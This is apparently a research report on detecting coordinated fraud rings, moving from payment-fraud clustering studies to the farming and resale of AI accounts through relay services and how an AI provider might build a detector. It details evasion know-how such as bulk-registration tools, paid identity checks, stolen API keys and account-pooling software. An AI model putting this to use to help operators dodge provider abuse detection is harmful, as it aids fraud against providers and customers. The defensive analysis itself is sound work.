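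In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security team inspected random samples and confirmed 99% to 100% of the accounts as malicious, depending on the type of action. For the three types of action that other Facebook detectors also covered, those detectors had missed 76% to 98% of the accounts SynchroTrap found. This is the best evidence so far that grouping can find abuse that checks on single accounts miss. However, these precision figures apply only to large clusters. SynchroTrap would not have flagged a ring of 20 accounts, however closely they acted together, and nobody knows how many malicious accounts it missed.

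Cao and colleagues also considered the method used by an earlier system, Clickstream, which is closer to FraudJudger's. Clickstream clustered 16,000 accounts on the Chinese social network Renren and judged each cluster by the number of known fake accounts in it. They rejected this method for Facebook partly because labels are hard to obtain, so many clusters would contain no labelled accounts. SynchroTrap uses cluster size as evidence instead. The accounts it catches can then be used as labelled examples to train a faster classifier.

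Both Facebook systems rely on the assumption that operators have limited resources and deadlines. Someone who rents machines by the hour and has promised a customer 5,000 followers by Friday can't spread the work over a year. Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of accounts that could use one address without detection, but the limit is about 10⁴⁹ for a week divided into one-hour periods, which is too high to restrict operators in practice.

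### The order of actions

Accounts in a ring may use separate devices at different hours but run the same script, so they all follow the same path through the site. Min, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Behavioral Sequence Clustering for Transaction Fraud Detection*, use such paths to find fraudulent purchases at an online shop. They noticed that honest buyers usually look at several similar items and compare prices, while some fraudsters go straight to an expensive item, buy it and leave.

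The FinDeepBehaviorCluster system records the pages a buyer visited before a purchase and the time spent on each. It feeds these to an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory of earlier steps. This LSTM reads in both directions and uses the time spent on pages to set each page's weight. The network learns by predicting the next event in a session, so it needs no fraud labels. Its internal state provides an embedding of 80 numbers, to which the system can add 67 features designed by fraud experts.

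The next step is to find clusters. FraudJudger uses k-means, which assigns every account to a cluster, so a ring's cluster also contains any unrelated accounts that are closer to it than to any other cluster.

HDBSCAN, which Liu also uses, looks for places where points are unusually close together:

1. For each point, it measures the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. This "core distance" is short in a crowded region and long in an empty one.
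2. It redefines the distance between two points as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. If two points are 0.2 apart but have core distances of 0.3 and 2.0, the new distance is 2.0. This pushes isolated points away from everything else.
3. It connects all the points with the shortest possible network of links, then removes the links one by one, starting with the longest. The network gradually breaks into pieces.
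4. It keeps the pieces that hold together longest and have at least a minimum number of members. It labels the remaining points as noise and leaves them out of every cluster.

Nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance. A tight ring of accounts can form its own cluster, but so can legitimate accounts that share a common habit.

Standard HDBSCAN took about two days on a training set of 400,000 purchases, so Min and colleagues wrote a version for graphics processors that ran in five minutes. They then tested several algorithms on 100,000 later purchases, using only the 80-number embedding.

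| Algorithm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| K-means with 12,000 clusters | 14% | 0.58% |
| Standard HDBSCAN | 8% | 0.20% |
| Faster HDBSCAN | 17% | 0.39% |

HDBSCAN's advantage is much less clear in these results than in theory. K-means had slightly lower precision than the faster version of HDBSCAN but found more of the fraud. Its 12,000 clusters averaged only 33 purchases each, which left less room for unrelated purchases. The two versions of HDBSCAN should find similar clusters, but the gap in precision between them was larger than the gap between k-means and the faster version. The results may therefore depend heavily on chance or on details of the set-up.

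FinDeepBehaviorCluster needs labels to decide which clusters are risky. It looks for clusters with a high density of known bad purchases, and also considers features such as cluster size. It counts a purchase as bad if it was confirmed as fraud or if the payment processor declined it. Declined payments appear in the records immediately, which partly solves the problem of late labels, although a processor can also decline an honest payment.

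In a larger test on five million purchases, the system used a series of past periods to judge purchases in the next one. With the embedding and the expert features together, precision was 70% and recall 3.3%. In a sample of the shop's traffic, the system prevented losses of $11,896 and lost $506 in profit. Precision was only 18% with the expert features alone, so the order and timing of page visits added a good deal. But precision with the embedding alone was also 70%, compared with 17% in the smaller test. Min and colleagues had raised the share of fraud in the training data for the larger test, so its precision may not hold under ordinary conditions.

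The system's recall is 3.3%, so it can only supplement other detectors. It also groups purchases, not accounts, so investigators still have to work out who controls the accounts behind a cluster. It relies on fraudsters using the site in a recognisably different way.

### Unusual groups that an analyst can explain

Another drawback of an embedding is that its numbers have no labels, so an analyst may see that 40 accounts are close together without knowing what they have in common. Min and colleagues address this by training a second model to describe each risky cluster with simple rules. One rule combines more than ten checkout events, no searches, an order above $150 and an email address at qq.com. Because qq.com is a large Chinese email provider with many honest users, the rules need human review before a platform acts on them.

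In FraudGuess, a system by Cordeiro and colleagues, analysts look for unusual groups on plots of simple features instead of using embeddings. One plot shows each card's number of payments against the number of distinct intervals between them. Most cards lie at the bottom left. A card that makes 100 payments exactly five seconds apart has only one distinct interval, so it appears at the top left, away from the others.

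A dashboard then shows the details of any card in the group, including the merchants it paid and the other cards that paid them. For one card, it showed 65 small, mostly round payments about 15 seconds apart, all to a merchant that had only one other transaction that day. The institution's experts judged this pattern highly suspicious. The card's owner and the merchant may have been working together.

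The institution had about 400 features for each payment, but Cordeiro and colleagues found that three to five were generally enough. They tested this with Isolation Forest, an algorithm that looks for cases that are easy to separate from the rest. Using five features and no labels, it had a precision of 86% in its 100 most suspicious cases, compared with 71% for XGBoost, a supervised method that used all the features. In the top 1,000, Isolation Forest's precision fell to 48%, while XGBoost's stayed at 71%. However, labels had been used to help select the five features, and the test covered only known types of fraud.

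FraudGuess can process 3.2 million payments in less than ten minutes, but someone has to look at the plots. Four features produce six plots, while 20 would produce 190. A more serious limitation is that each feature describes a single card. The method assumes that each fraudulent card repeats its behaviour. If a ring makes only a few payments with each card, all its cards stay in the crowded part of the plot. FraudGuess is therefore better at finding automated accounts than at finding rings whose members look ordinary individually.

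### Starting from the damage

All these methods start with the behaviour of accounts or the links between them. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) starts with the result of the manipulation, such as a distorted set of product ratings, and checks which accounts were involved only after measuring the distortion. This order prevents the system from using the same suspicious account both to define an anomaly and to explain it.

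The method compares each block of new ratings with the product's history. Suppose half of the past ratings were four stars and half were five, but a new block of 30 has nine fours and 21 fives. Six of the 30 ratings would have to move by one star to restore the usual balance, an average of 0.2 stars per rating. This average is called the Wasserstein-1 distance. Even honest blocks of 30 would differ from the history by about 0.07 on average, so the method subtracts this amount, which leaves 0.13 as evidence.

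Every account that contributed to the block, honest or not, then receives 0.13 points for each rating it gave. The evidence in other blocks may be negative, so an honest reviewer's points should tend to cancel out, while an account that repeatedly appears in distorted blocks keeps accumulating points.

Guo and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions. If the history is an accurate guide and nobody manipulates the ratings, the evidence averages zero, so active users don't gain points merely by being active. For the case where there is a campaign, they compare an account that acts only while the campaign is running with an equally active honest account that acts at times unrelated to it. The expected gap between the two scores grows steadily with time, as long as the campaign's account encounters more positive evidence on average.

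They also calculate how long it takes to tell the two accounts apart. Suppose the campaign's account is expected to gain at least Δ on the honest one in each period, whatever happened earlier, and the actual gain differs from the expected gain by at most c. After T periods, the probability that the campaign's account is not ahead is at most exp(−TΔ²/2c²). If Δ is 0.1 and c is 0.5, this bound falls below 1% after 231 periods.

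This guarantee applies to one pair of accounts, not to a whole platform. If each of a million honest accounts has a 1% chance of scoring at least as high as the manipulator, 10,000 of them could do so. Guo and colleagues also stress that a high score doesn't prove coordination or bad intent.

To test the method, they altered historical Amazon reviews by changing six ratings in each block of 30 to five stars and assigning them to invented accounts. When each invented account had one manipulated rating, the method did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.500. With 16 ratings per account, the AUC rose to 0.797. Counting each account's reviews worked even better, because few real accounts had reviewed so many of the selected products. So they gave each invented account a twin with the same activity but unaltered ratings. Counting reviews could not separate the twins, while the method had an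 AUC of 0.744.

The twins show that the distortion contains information about who caused it, but the method is far from practical. An investigator would have to check 5,144 accounts to find half of the invented ones among about 1.68 million. Ranking accounts by their number of reviews would require only 907 checks.

The method also depends on how the campaign operates. In a simulation, the AUC was 1.000 when the campaign was active a fifth of the time but only 0.507 when it never stopped, because honest accounts encountered as much distortion as the campaign's own accounts did. Guo and colleagues exclude disposable accounts from their claims, since an account that acts only once can't build up a score. The method also needs an outcome that the ring distorts. Fake reviews change a product's ratings, but a ring that only uses up free allowances may not noticeably change any total.

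### How the methods compare

The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | Does it need confirmed labels? | Can it find a ring with no known member? | Does it fail if the ring reuses no identifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identifiers (Liu) | Not to form clusters, but signs of fraud help to rank them | Yes | Yes |
| Synchronised actions (Beutel and colleagues; Cao and colleagues) | No | Yes, if the ring is large enough | Only the versions that compare IP addresses; the others need a shared target |
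| Sequences of actions (Min and colleagues) | Yes, to choose the risky clusters; declined payments also count | Only if it behaves like known or declined fraud | No |
| Unusual groups (Cordeiro and colleagues) | Not to run, but labels helped to select features | Yes, if its accounts stand out individually and an analyst notices them | No |
| Aggregate distortion (Guo and colleagues) | No | Yes, if it distorts a measured outcome | No, but each account must take part repeatedly |

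## How are AI accounts farmed and resold, and what traces does this leave?

A ring that resells AI access usually earns little from each account, so it can't afford to prepare every account separately. It reuses devices, software and suppliers, and the AI provider can see some of this reuse.

### The supply chain

People who buy cheap access to Claude rarely deal with whoever opened the account. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes the trade in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Account merchants register accounts in bulk or buy them from others. They rely on separate suppliers for payment cards, proxies and phone numbers that can receive verification codes. Relay services pool the accounts behind one interface and sell access to developers, companies and smaller resellers. Most participants run only one or two of these stages, so banning a relay's accounts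 leaves its suppliers and customers in place. Qian, who relies partly on informal conversations, says a replacement can be running within hours.

Some merchants collect the free credit given to new customers, while others resell unused allowances, exploit educational discounts or split a $200 monthly subscription among several people. Other sources of access include stolen cards, chargebacks and customer-support chatbots that will answer unrelated requests, according to Willison's (2026) summary of an investigation by Matt Lenhard.

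Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 relay services by searching the code behind research papers. The services' addresses appeared in the code for 187 papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time of writing.

Relays also serve customers who want model outputs for distillation. In *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, Dekker (2026) found sellers on Telegram who openly advertised access for this purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three AI companies.

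### What an account has to earn

Relays charge far less than the official price. In August 2026, the identity-management company Okta reported discounts of 70% to 90%. Dekker found access through one type of account being sold at 6% of Anthropic's rate.

Suppose an operator gets usage worth V at official prices from an account before the allowance runs out or the provider bans the account. If the operator resells this usage at a fraction p of the official price, the account brings in pV. Replacing the account is worthwhile only if pV is greater than c, the cost of a new one.

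The operators of Poison Claude, a relay that Okta examined, say on their website that they pool accounts holding free credit and charge 5% to 15% of the official price. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered new customers $100 in credit, which would bring in $5 to $15 at those prices. But a seller listed in DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* asks $30, $45 or $70 for a ready-made AWS account. AWS offered another $100 for completing certain tasks, though even $200 of credit resold at 15% would only cover the price of the $30 account. The comparison is rough because the more expensive accounts may hold more credit, but it suggests that a relay like this needs a much cheaper source of accounts. Okta thinks the relay's accounts probably came from fraudulent registration.

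The margin can be even smaller. Qian mentions a $5 credit for new Anthropic API accounts. An operator who resells it at 10% of the official price gets 50 cents, which has to cover the phone number, email address and internet connection used at sign-up and is too little to buy a new phone for each account.

A provider can make a ring unprofitable without finding every account. If an account costs $1 to create and brings in $10 unless it is banned before earning anything, the provider has to catch more than 90% of the ring's accounts for the ring to lose money. If creating an account costs $5, catching more than half is enough. In general, the required recall is 1 − c/(pV), where c is the cost of creating an account and pV is the revenue from one that isn't caught. Anything that makes accounts more expensive to create therefore reduces the share the provider has to catch.

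The speed of a ban also matters. With the $1 account and a resale price of 10% of the list price, the operator breaks even after $10 of usage, so a ban causes a loss only if it comes before that point.

Making accounts harder to open can also drive away honest customers. Stytch's *Stopping AI and LLM abuse*, a vendor's description of its work for the coding tool Kilo Code, says Kilo Code hesitated to require a credit card because most developers wouldn't enter one just to try a new tool. Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a device, and says it hasn't seen them in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks. But Okta sells passkey support, and passkeys may be absent only because few services require them.

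Identity checks cost operators more, but operators can pay to get past those too. Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks, and that iris scans for an earlier identity scheme, Worldcoin, sold for less than $30. Paying $30 for an identity might make sense for a $200 subscription, but not for a $5 credit. Even with the subscription, though, an operator reselling at 10% of the official price would have to sell usage officially priced at $2,000 a month to cover the subscription fee, so the account would probably run close to its limits day and night.

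### Other ways for a relay to earn money

The condition pV > c leaves out several sources of income, such as charging for an expensive model and using a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues tested three relays and found that the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of questions correctly on a medical test, compared with 84% for the official version. Of the 24 combinations of relay and model (eight models on each relay), 11 failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers.

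The practice isn't universal. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays with questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 could answer and cheaper models often couldn't. Seven of the ten low-priced relays gave noticeably different results from the official service for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Altered instructions or settings could also explain why relays' results differed from the official service's. The sample excluded relays without an English interface and those that took only cryptocurrency, so it misses much of the market that Qian describes.

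A relay can also overstate how much its customers use. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Wu and colleagues found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. They could check the account balance at one of the five and confirm that customers paid for the extra tokens.

Finally, the relay can keep its customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Qian reports that several Chinese developers call this the real source of profit, but says it is unverified whether relays do it systematically. If the developers are right, a relay could sell access at a loss, and making accounts more expensive would do less to stop it.

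### Traces of bulk sign-up

At an AI video company with a free trial, Okta logged more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 IP addresses. Its August report dates these attempts from June 2023 to July 2026. But Kirk (2026), a director of the same team, says in a later article, *Inside the underground market for AI access*, that they took place within one month, so the 2023 start date is probably an error. Over one month, the attempts averaged about 418 per address, or 14 a day, which could easily stay under a loose per-address limit. Many of the email addresses used disposable domains, but the most common domain was qq.com, which is too popular to be evidence of abuse by itself.

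Dekker's analysis of a bulk registration tool shows that accounts can share details even when an operator tries to make each one look different. The tool creates accounts for Kiro, an Amazon coding assistant that can use Claude. It invents the technical details that a browser would normally report, so Amazon can't treat them as proof of a real device. But it draws these details, and the names in many of the email addresses, from fixed lists. It also gives the same client name and time zone every time.

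The time zone is UTC+8, which covers all of China as well as Singapore and Western Australia, so it is weak evidence on its own. It is more suspicious if the IP address is on another continent, though travellers and VPN users can produce the same mismatch. The tool's developer could also change any of these details once they became known.

It is harder to make thousands of invented devices resemble a real population. The fraud-detection company Rupt compared real users' devices with those reported by a card-testing ring, which used fake accounts to check stolen card numbers. All of the ring's devices reported Windows 10, compared with 22% of real ones. All also left certain detailed fields empty, compared with 0.3% of real ones.

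Empty fields are a far more useful trace than Windows 10. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 400 abusive accounts among 100,000, the ring and the honest users match Rupt's percentages. Flagging every Windows 10 device would catch the ring along with about 21,900 honest users, a precision of 1.8%. Flagging empty fields would catch the ring and about 300 honest users, a precision of 57%. Rupt, a vendor, chose this case for its blog, so other rings may be more careful. Some are less careful, though. In another case, Rupt traced about 400 fake accounts to a single device.

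### Traces of stolen access

An operator can also steal access to accounts that honest customers opened. Kirk's team analysed data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. It included thousands of valid session tokens, which keep a user logged in, for AI and other technology companies, as well as dozens of working API keys, which let software use an account. Accounts obtained this way have different owners and ordinary histories, so a search for similar sign-ups won't group them.

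The thief's behaviour can still connect stolen accounts. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment that left fake AWS credentials on decoy servers. Over six days, machines running the same script took 53 of them. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thief tried to use the credentials with the cheapest AI model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. On one occasion, 17 sets went to a single machine. If those 17 sets had belonged to real customers, Amazon could have seen a burst of identical first requests from otherwise unconnected accounts.

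Theft also produces better labels than account farming does. The owner of a stolen account has a reason to report the abuse, like a cardholder who disputes a charge, whereas a farmed free trial doesn't leave anyone with a bill to dispute. Kirk describes a customer who received a $25,000 bill for usage he hadn't authorised.

### Traces of pooling

To use many accounts as one service, a relay needs software that receives each customer's request, chooses an account and returns the answer. Hou and colleagues studied projects that do this with free AI products. They began with 76 projects identified by hand, then used 24 searches to collect about 5,000 more candidates from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A project qualified if it accepted requests through its own API, passed them to a free AI product and returned the answers. An AI coding agent traced these steps in the code, and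 the researchers checked all 510 projects it selected, confirming 507. They also found two qualifying projects among 100 rejected ones. If the same rate applies to all the rejected candidates, the study missed about 90 qualifying projects.

The 513 projects described earlier have 1,588 routes to 64 AI services. On 83.2% of the routes, the code sends requests directly to the service without running its website or app. A real website also loads pages and reports clicks, so requests for answers without that other traffic could be a trace. However, some projects imitate parts of that traffic, and another 14.4% of the routes use a real browser.

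The code chooses among several accounts on 19.1% of the routes, and how it chooses affects when a provider sees each account in use. One project in the study uses the first account on its list that still has some allowance and moves to the next when that runs out, so its accounts would tend to become active one after another. Another project picks an account at random for each request, so its accounts would be active over the same hours and receive similar numbers of requests. A detector that looks only for simultaneous activity could find the second project's accounts but miss the first project's.

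Many operators run the same software. Hou and colleagues found 1,828 code changes that appeared in more than one project, and ten projects had 89% of the stars that GitHub users give to projects they like. Eleven of the 17 relays that Zhang and colleagues identified used the open-source program One API or programs derived from it. A provider could therefore find a large share of the pooling by learning to recognise a few popular programs. But two accounts that use the same program may belong to unconnected hobbyists, and Willison notes that One API and its successor New API have legitimate uses.

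Some repackaging involves no accounts. One project gets answers through ChatGPT's free access, which requires no registration. Because these requests have no account history to compare, OpenAI would have to group them by network address, timing or content.

### Traces of resale

A relay's accounts carry the requests of its many unrelated customers. One account may receive questions about tax law, Python code and a school essay within a minute, in three languages. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, warns that this mixture can make malicious activity hard to detect. The mixture also makes the accounts' content less alike, which weakens any method that groups accounts by the topics of their requests.

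A relay that switches accounts mid-conversation can leave a more specific trace. A model needs the earlier messages to continue a conversation, so the relay must resend them through the new account. Hou and colleagues found that the software rebuilds the prompt or conversation history on half of the routes. Qian notes that frequent switching also prevents customers from benefiting from the provider's cache, which makes repeated text cheaper to process. The provider may therefore see a long conversation begin in one account and continue in another, with the earlier messages repeated word for word. This is much stronger evidence that the accounts are connected than a shared topic is, but finding it requires comparing content across accounts.

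The extra tokens that Wu and colleagues found could point to another trace. If a relay adds the same hidden instructions to every request, the provider will see identical text across the relay's accounts. The provider will see nothing unusual if the relay merely inflates the token count on the customer's bill, and Wu and colleagues could not tell which was happening.

### Traces by stage

The table lists what operators tend to repeat at each stage and how honest users could produce the same pattern.

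| Stage | What the operator repeats | What the provider can see | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Scripts, device details, email domains, phone numbers | Many similar accounts from a few addresses or in a short period | A class or company signing up together |
| Payment and free credit | Cards, billing addresses, the same promotion | One card on several accounts, or accounts that use up their credit and never pay | A family or company card, or people who tried the product and left |
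| Theft | The same test of each stolen key | One machine using many customers' keys within seconds | A contractor who manages several customers' systems |
| Pooling | Relay software, servers, the rule for choosing accounts | Requests without normal website traffic, or accounts that take over from one another | Separate people running the same public program |
| Resale | Added instructions, customers' conversations | Identical text across accounts, or a conversation that moves between them | A popular coding tool's standard instructions, or one person with a work and a home account |
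| Replacement after a ban | Suppliers and customers | New accounts that resume the banned accounts' work | New customers who happen to have similar work |

Traces from different stages can point to different people. A merchant may sell accounts to five relays, and each relay may buy from several merchants. Grouping accounts by sign-up details would then put the five relays' accounts together, while grouping them by usage would separate the relays but mix accounts from different merchants. Both groupings could be correct, but a provider needs the usage traces to close one relay and the sign-up traces to cut off the supply.

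The records may also be split between companies. Poison Claude sells access to Anthropic's models, but the credit it describes comes from AWS accounts, so Amazon holds the sign-up and payment records. Anthropic would need Amazon's help to group those accounts by how they were created.

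## How would an AI provider build such a detector?

AI providers report that they look for groups of coordinated accounts, but they have not published their methods (Khilar, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, 2026). Anthropic has disclosed an outline. In February 2026, it mentioned "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools for detecting coordinated activity across many accounts. It also listed some of the evidence its investigators had used, including IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company uses metadata to find accounts that belong to relay services, then tries to trace them to one organisation so it can act against them all together.

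Anthropic hasn't explained how it calculates features, weighs them or forms clusters. An outsider can only infer those steps from payment systems and academic experiments.

### From payment records to AI records

Most of the data that Deng and Ruan used for FraudJudger has a counterpart at an AI service. In the table, "documented" means Anthropic has named the counterpart as evidence of coordinated abuse, and "inferred" means the counterpart comes only from the comparison with payments.

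| Payment record | AI counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Tokens in the request and answer, or their cost | Inferred |
| Merchant | Task and model | Documented for the task, inferred for the model |
| Time of payment | Times when the request arrives and the answer ends | Documented for coordinated timing in general |
| Payment type and channel | Kind of request (chat, image, tool use) and route (app, API, cloud reseller) | Inferred |
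| Balance afterwards | Remaining credit or allowance | Inferred |
| Operation log, such as password changes and balance checks | Client telemetry, such as logins, new API keys and pages opened | Inferred |
| Device | Browser details, client software, time zone | Partly documented |
| IP address | IP address | Documented |
| Card or bank account | The same, if the customer pays | Documented |

The device row is partly documented. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that Anthropic built a fingerprinting system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones.

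A million tokens cost far more on a large model than on a small one, so cost is a better feature than token count for finding free-trial abuse. Stripe's *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products* warns that abusers choose the most expensive operations, such as very long inputs and images at maximum resolution.

The closest counterpart to a merchant is the model an account uses, but sharing a model is weaker evidence of coordination. A payment platform has a huge number of merchants, so 50 accounts all paying the same obscure one suggests that they are connected. An AI provider may offer only a dozen models, and thousands of unrelated customers use each of them. Accounts on an AI service also don't send anything to each other, so the provider can't follow money from one account to the next.

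Telemetry may be more useful. Stripe advises AI companies to look for new accounts that call the API immediately without opening the product's website, or that follow the same sequence of actions as other accounts.

### What payments don't have

The main signal an AI provider can add to those used in payment-fraud detection is the text of requests. A payment might carry a short reference, while a request to an AI model can contain thousands of words, including instructions that the operator's software adds automatically. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data.

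An AI service also records how it produced each answer. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) analyses logs of 6.12 billion requests, which include an anonymised user ID, the time until the answer began and the number of cached tokens. Cached tokens are text that the service had recently processed and could reuse. If a new account's first request has many of them, another account may have recently sent the same opening text. The provider could notice this overlap without reading the request, but only if different customers share a cache.

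### Choosing what to compare

A business customer usually has an organisation account with several API keys, so a provider that compared individual keys would mistake many companies for rings. Khilar included an honest company with ten keys in a timing experiment because its traffic looks exactly like a ring's. The organisation is therefore the better unit to compare for API customers, and the account is the natural one for people who use a chat application.

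To detect stolen access, the provider also needs features for each key. If a thief uses one of a company's 30 keys, the company's own requests can hide the thief's in the organisation's averages. A payment card is a poor unit of analysis because many free accounts don't have one, but a shared card is good evidence for linking accounts.

A provider can also examine all the traffic from a period together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) does this by comparing each window of requests with harmless windows from the past. This can reveal that someone is extracting a model's abilities, but not which accounts are responsible. Such a detector can also be hard to calibrate. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested one that should have raised a false alarm in 1% of weeks but did so in 11.6%.

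### Building and scaling the features

Deng and Ruan used 30 days of records, and Liu used 90. An AI provider can't wait that long if a software agent can exhaust a free trial in minutes. The provider could calculate the same features over an account's first ten minutes, first day and first week. Payment companies already have systems for this. Stripe's *Shepherd* describes one that recalculates batch features at intervals and updates streaming features as events arrive.

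Features measured over short windows are less reliable, because three requests are too few to show an account's daily rhythm. In the text study, Khilar monitored only accounts with at least ten requests in a week.

The provider then has to put the features on a common scale. Suppose one account uses 2,000 tokens and another uses 2 million, while the share of requests about code is 0.1 for one and 0.9 for the other. In a simple distance calculation, the difference of 0.8 would have almost no effect next to the difference of 1,998,000 tokens. Taking the base-10 logarithm of the token count reduces a thousandfold difference to 3. The provider can then subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that for any feature a value of 2 means "two standard deviations above average".

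The logarithm is especially important for AI traffic. *ServeGen* (2025), an analysis of real workloads, found that a few large clients cause most of the bursts, while most clients are stable and predictable. Without the logarithm, those few would inflate the standard deviation and make the other clients look alike.

The averages also have to keep up with changes in ordinary use. Khilar's thresholds, set once on early weeks, produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the target 1%. Comparing each week with recent ones worked better, but only if accounts from different past weeks weren't mixed. Real users sometimes act together, as when hundreds of students work on the same homework problems before a deadline. Mixing the weeks would break up these groups, and the provider would underestimate how similar honest accounts can be.

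### Turning text and behaviour into embeddings

A provider can use a language model to turn each request into an embedding, then average an account's embeddings to describe the account. Because most requests have a lot in common, the provider should subtract the average for the whole service. Khilar's most robust text detector then uses only the direction of the remaining difference, not its size. If size were included, someone who asks only about chess could dominate the search for groups.

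The average of an account's prompt embeddings mostly captures their topic. Two accounts in a ring may use the same template for different topics, so the provider could also embed the template's fixed instructions separately from the text that changes. No provider has disclosed doing this, but Anthropic says highly repetitive prompt structures are a sign of distillation.

To analyse behaviour, the provider could train FraudJudger's label-free autoencoder on features of AI use, or use a model that learns from the order of an account's actions. The provider could also combine text and behaviour in one system. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, which adds text embeddings to a network of product reviews. FraudSquad can find accounts that post at the same times and whose reviews have a similar machine-written structure.

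### A combined similarity score

Liu's method of merging accounts that share a card or phone number carries over directly. The provider would merge these accounts before comparing behaviour. It could then calculate a score for each remaining pair, A and B:

S(A, B) = w₁T + w₂P + w₃M + w₄L

Each of the four similarities is between 0 and 1:

- T compares timing. For each hour of the day, take the share of each account's requests that falls in that hour. T is the sum of the smaller shares, so it is 1 for identical timetables and 0 for accounts that are never active in the same hour.
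- P compares prompts. It is the cosine similarity of the accounts' average embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Negative values count as 0.
- M compares the models that the accounts use, and works in the same way as T.
- L is the share of three weaker identifiers (device, browser cookie and IP address) that the accounts have in common. Liu also counts each type only once per pair.

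The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1, so the score also stays between 0 and 1. No provider has published such weights. A plausible choice is 0.35 each for timing and prompts and 0.15 each for models and identifiers. Model choice gets a low weight because many honest customers use the same models. Identifiers also get a low weight because a careful ring won't reuse them, and a ring that does reuse them will often share a card or phone number as well.

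The provider adds the four numbers instead of multiplying them for the same reason. If it multiplied them, two accounts with no device or address in common would score zero, however alike they were in other ways. The formula also leaves out the total number of requests, so that it doesn't group accounts just because they are equally busy.

A provider with some confirmed rings could estimate the weights instead of guessing them. It would take pairs of accounts from the same ring and random pairs of ordinary accounts, then fit a logistic regression, a standard method for finding the weighted sum that best separates two classes. A ring of 400 accounts supplies 79,800 pairs, but they all reflect the habits of one operator. Weights from two or three rings could therefore work badly on the next ring.

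### An invented example

Suppose 100,000 accounts open in a week, and 400 of them belong to one ring. Each of the 400 has its own card, device and IP address, so L is 0 and the provider has no identifier to link them. They all run a script that makes 90 requests a day at even intervals, uses the same prompt template and mostly chooses the most capable model.

Accounts A and B belong to the ring, and C belongs to an ordinary user.

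A and B spread their requests almost evenly over 24 hours, so their timing score T is 0.98. C splits its requests equally among eight hours of the day. A sends about 4.2% of its requests in each of those hours, so T for A and C is 8 × 4.2%, or about 0.33.

Real prompt embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that, after subtracting the average, A is (3, 1), B is (2, 2) and C is (−1, 4). The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For A and B, it is (3×2 + 1×2) ÷ (√10 × √8) = 0.89. For A and C, it is (−3 + 4) ÷ (√10 × √17) = 0.08.

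Account A sends 90% of its requests to the most capable model and 10% to a cheap one, B sends 85% and 15%, and C sends 20% and 80%. M is 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95 for A and B, and 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 for A and C.

| | Weight | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing (T) | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Prompts (P) | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Models (M) | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Identifiers (L) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
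| Combined score | | 0.80 | 0.19 |

The 100,000 accounts make about five billion pairs. To avoid comparing every pair, the provider can use a search index that finds each account's closest neighbours. The provider then links every pair that scores above a threshold, say 0.7.

Suppose each ring member passes this threshold with 90% of the others, which gives it about 359 links, while unrelated accounts pass it in only one pair in a million. The 39.84 million pairs of one ring member and one outsider would then produce about 40 links by chance. If one link were enough to join a cluster, the ring's cluster would gain about 40 outsiders and a few more accounts linked to them. Requiring at least ten links to other members keeps them out, since an unrelated account is very unlikely to have even two. Density-based algorithms such as HDBSCAN apply the same idea without a fixed threshold.

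If the provider lowered the threshold until one unrelated pair in 50,000 passed, each account would have about two links by chance. In a random network with that many links, about 80% of accounts would be connected to one another, directly or through other accounts, so the single-link rule would put them all in one cluster.

Honest accounts can also resemble each other for reasons other than chance. Suppose 40 people followed the same online tutorial and run its script with the default schedule, template and model. Their accounts have as many links to the ring as its own members do. Suppose also that 20 of the ring's accounts opened on the last day and made too few requests to compare. The resulting cluster has 420 accounts, 380 from the ring and 40 from the tutorial, and the provider can't use the scores to separate the two groups.

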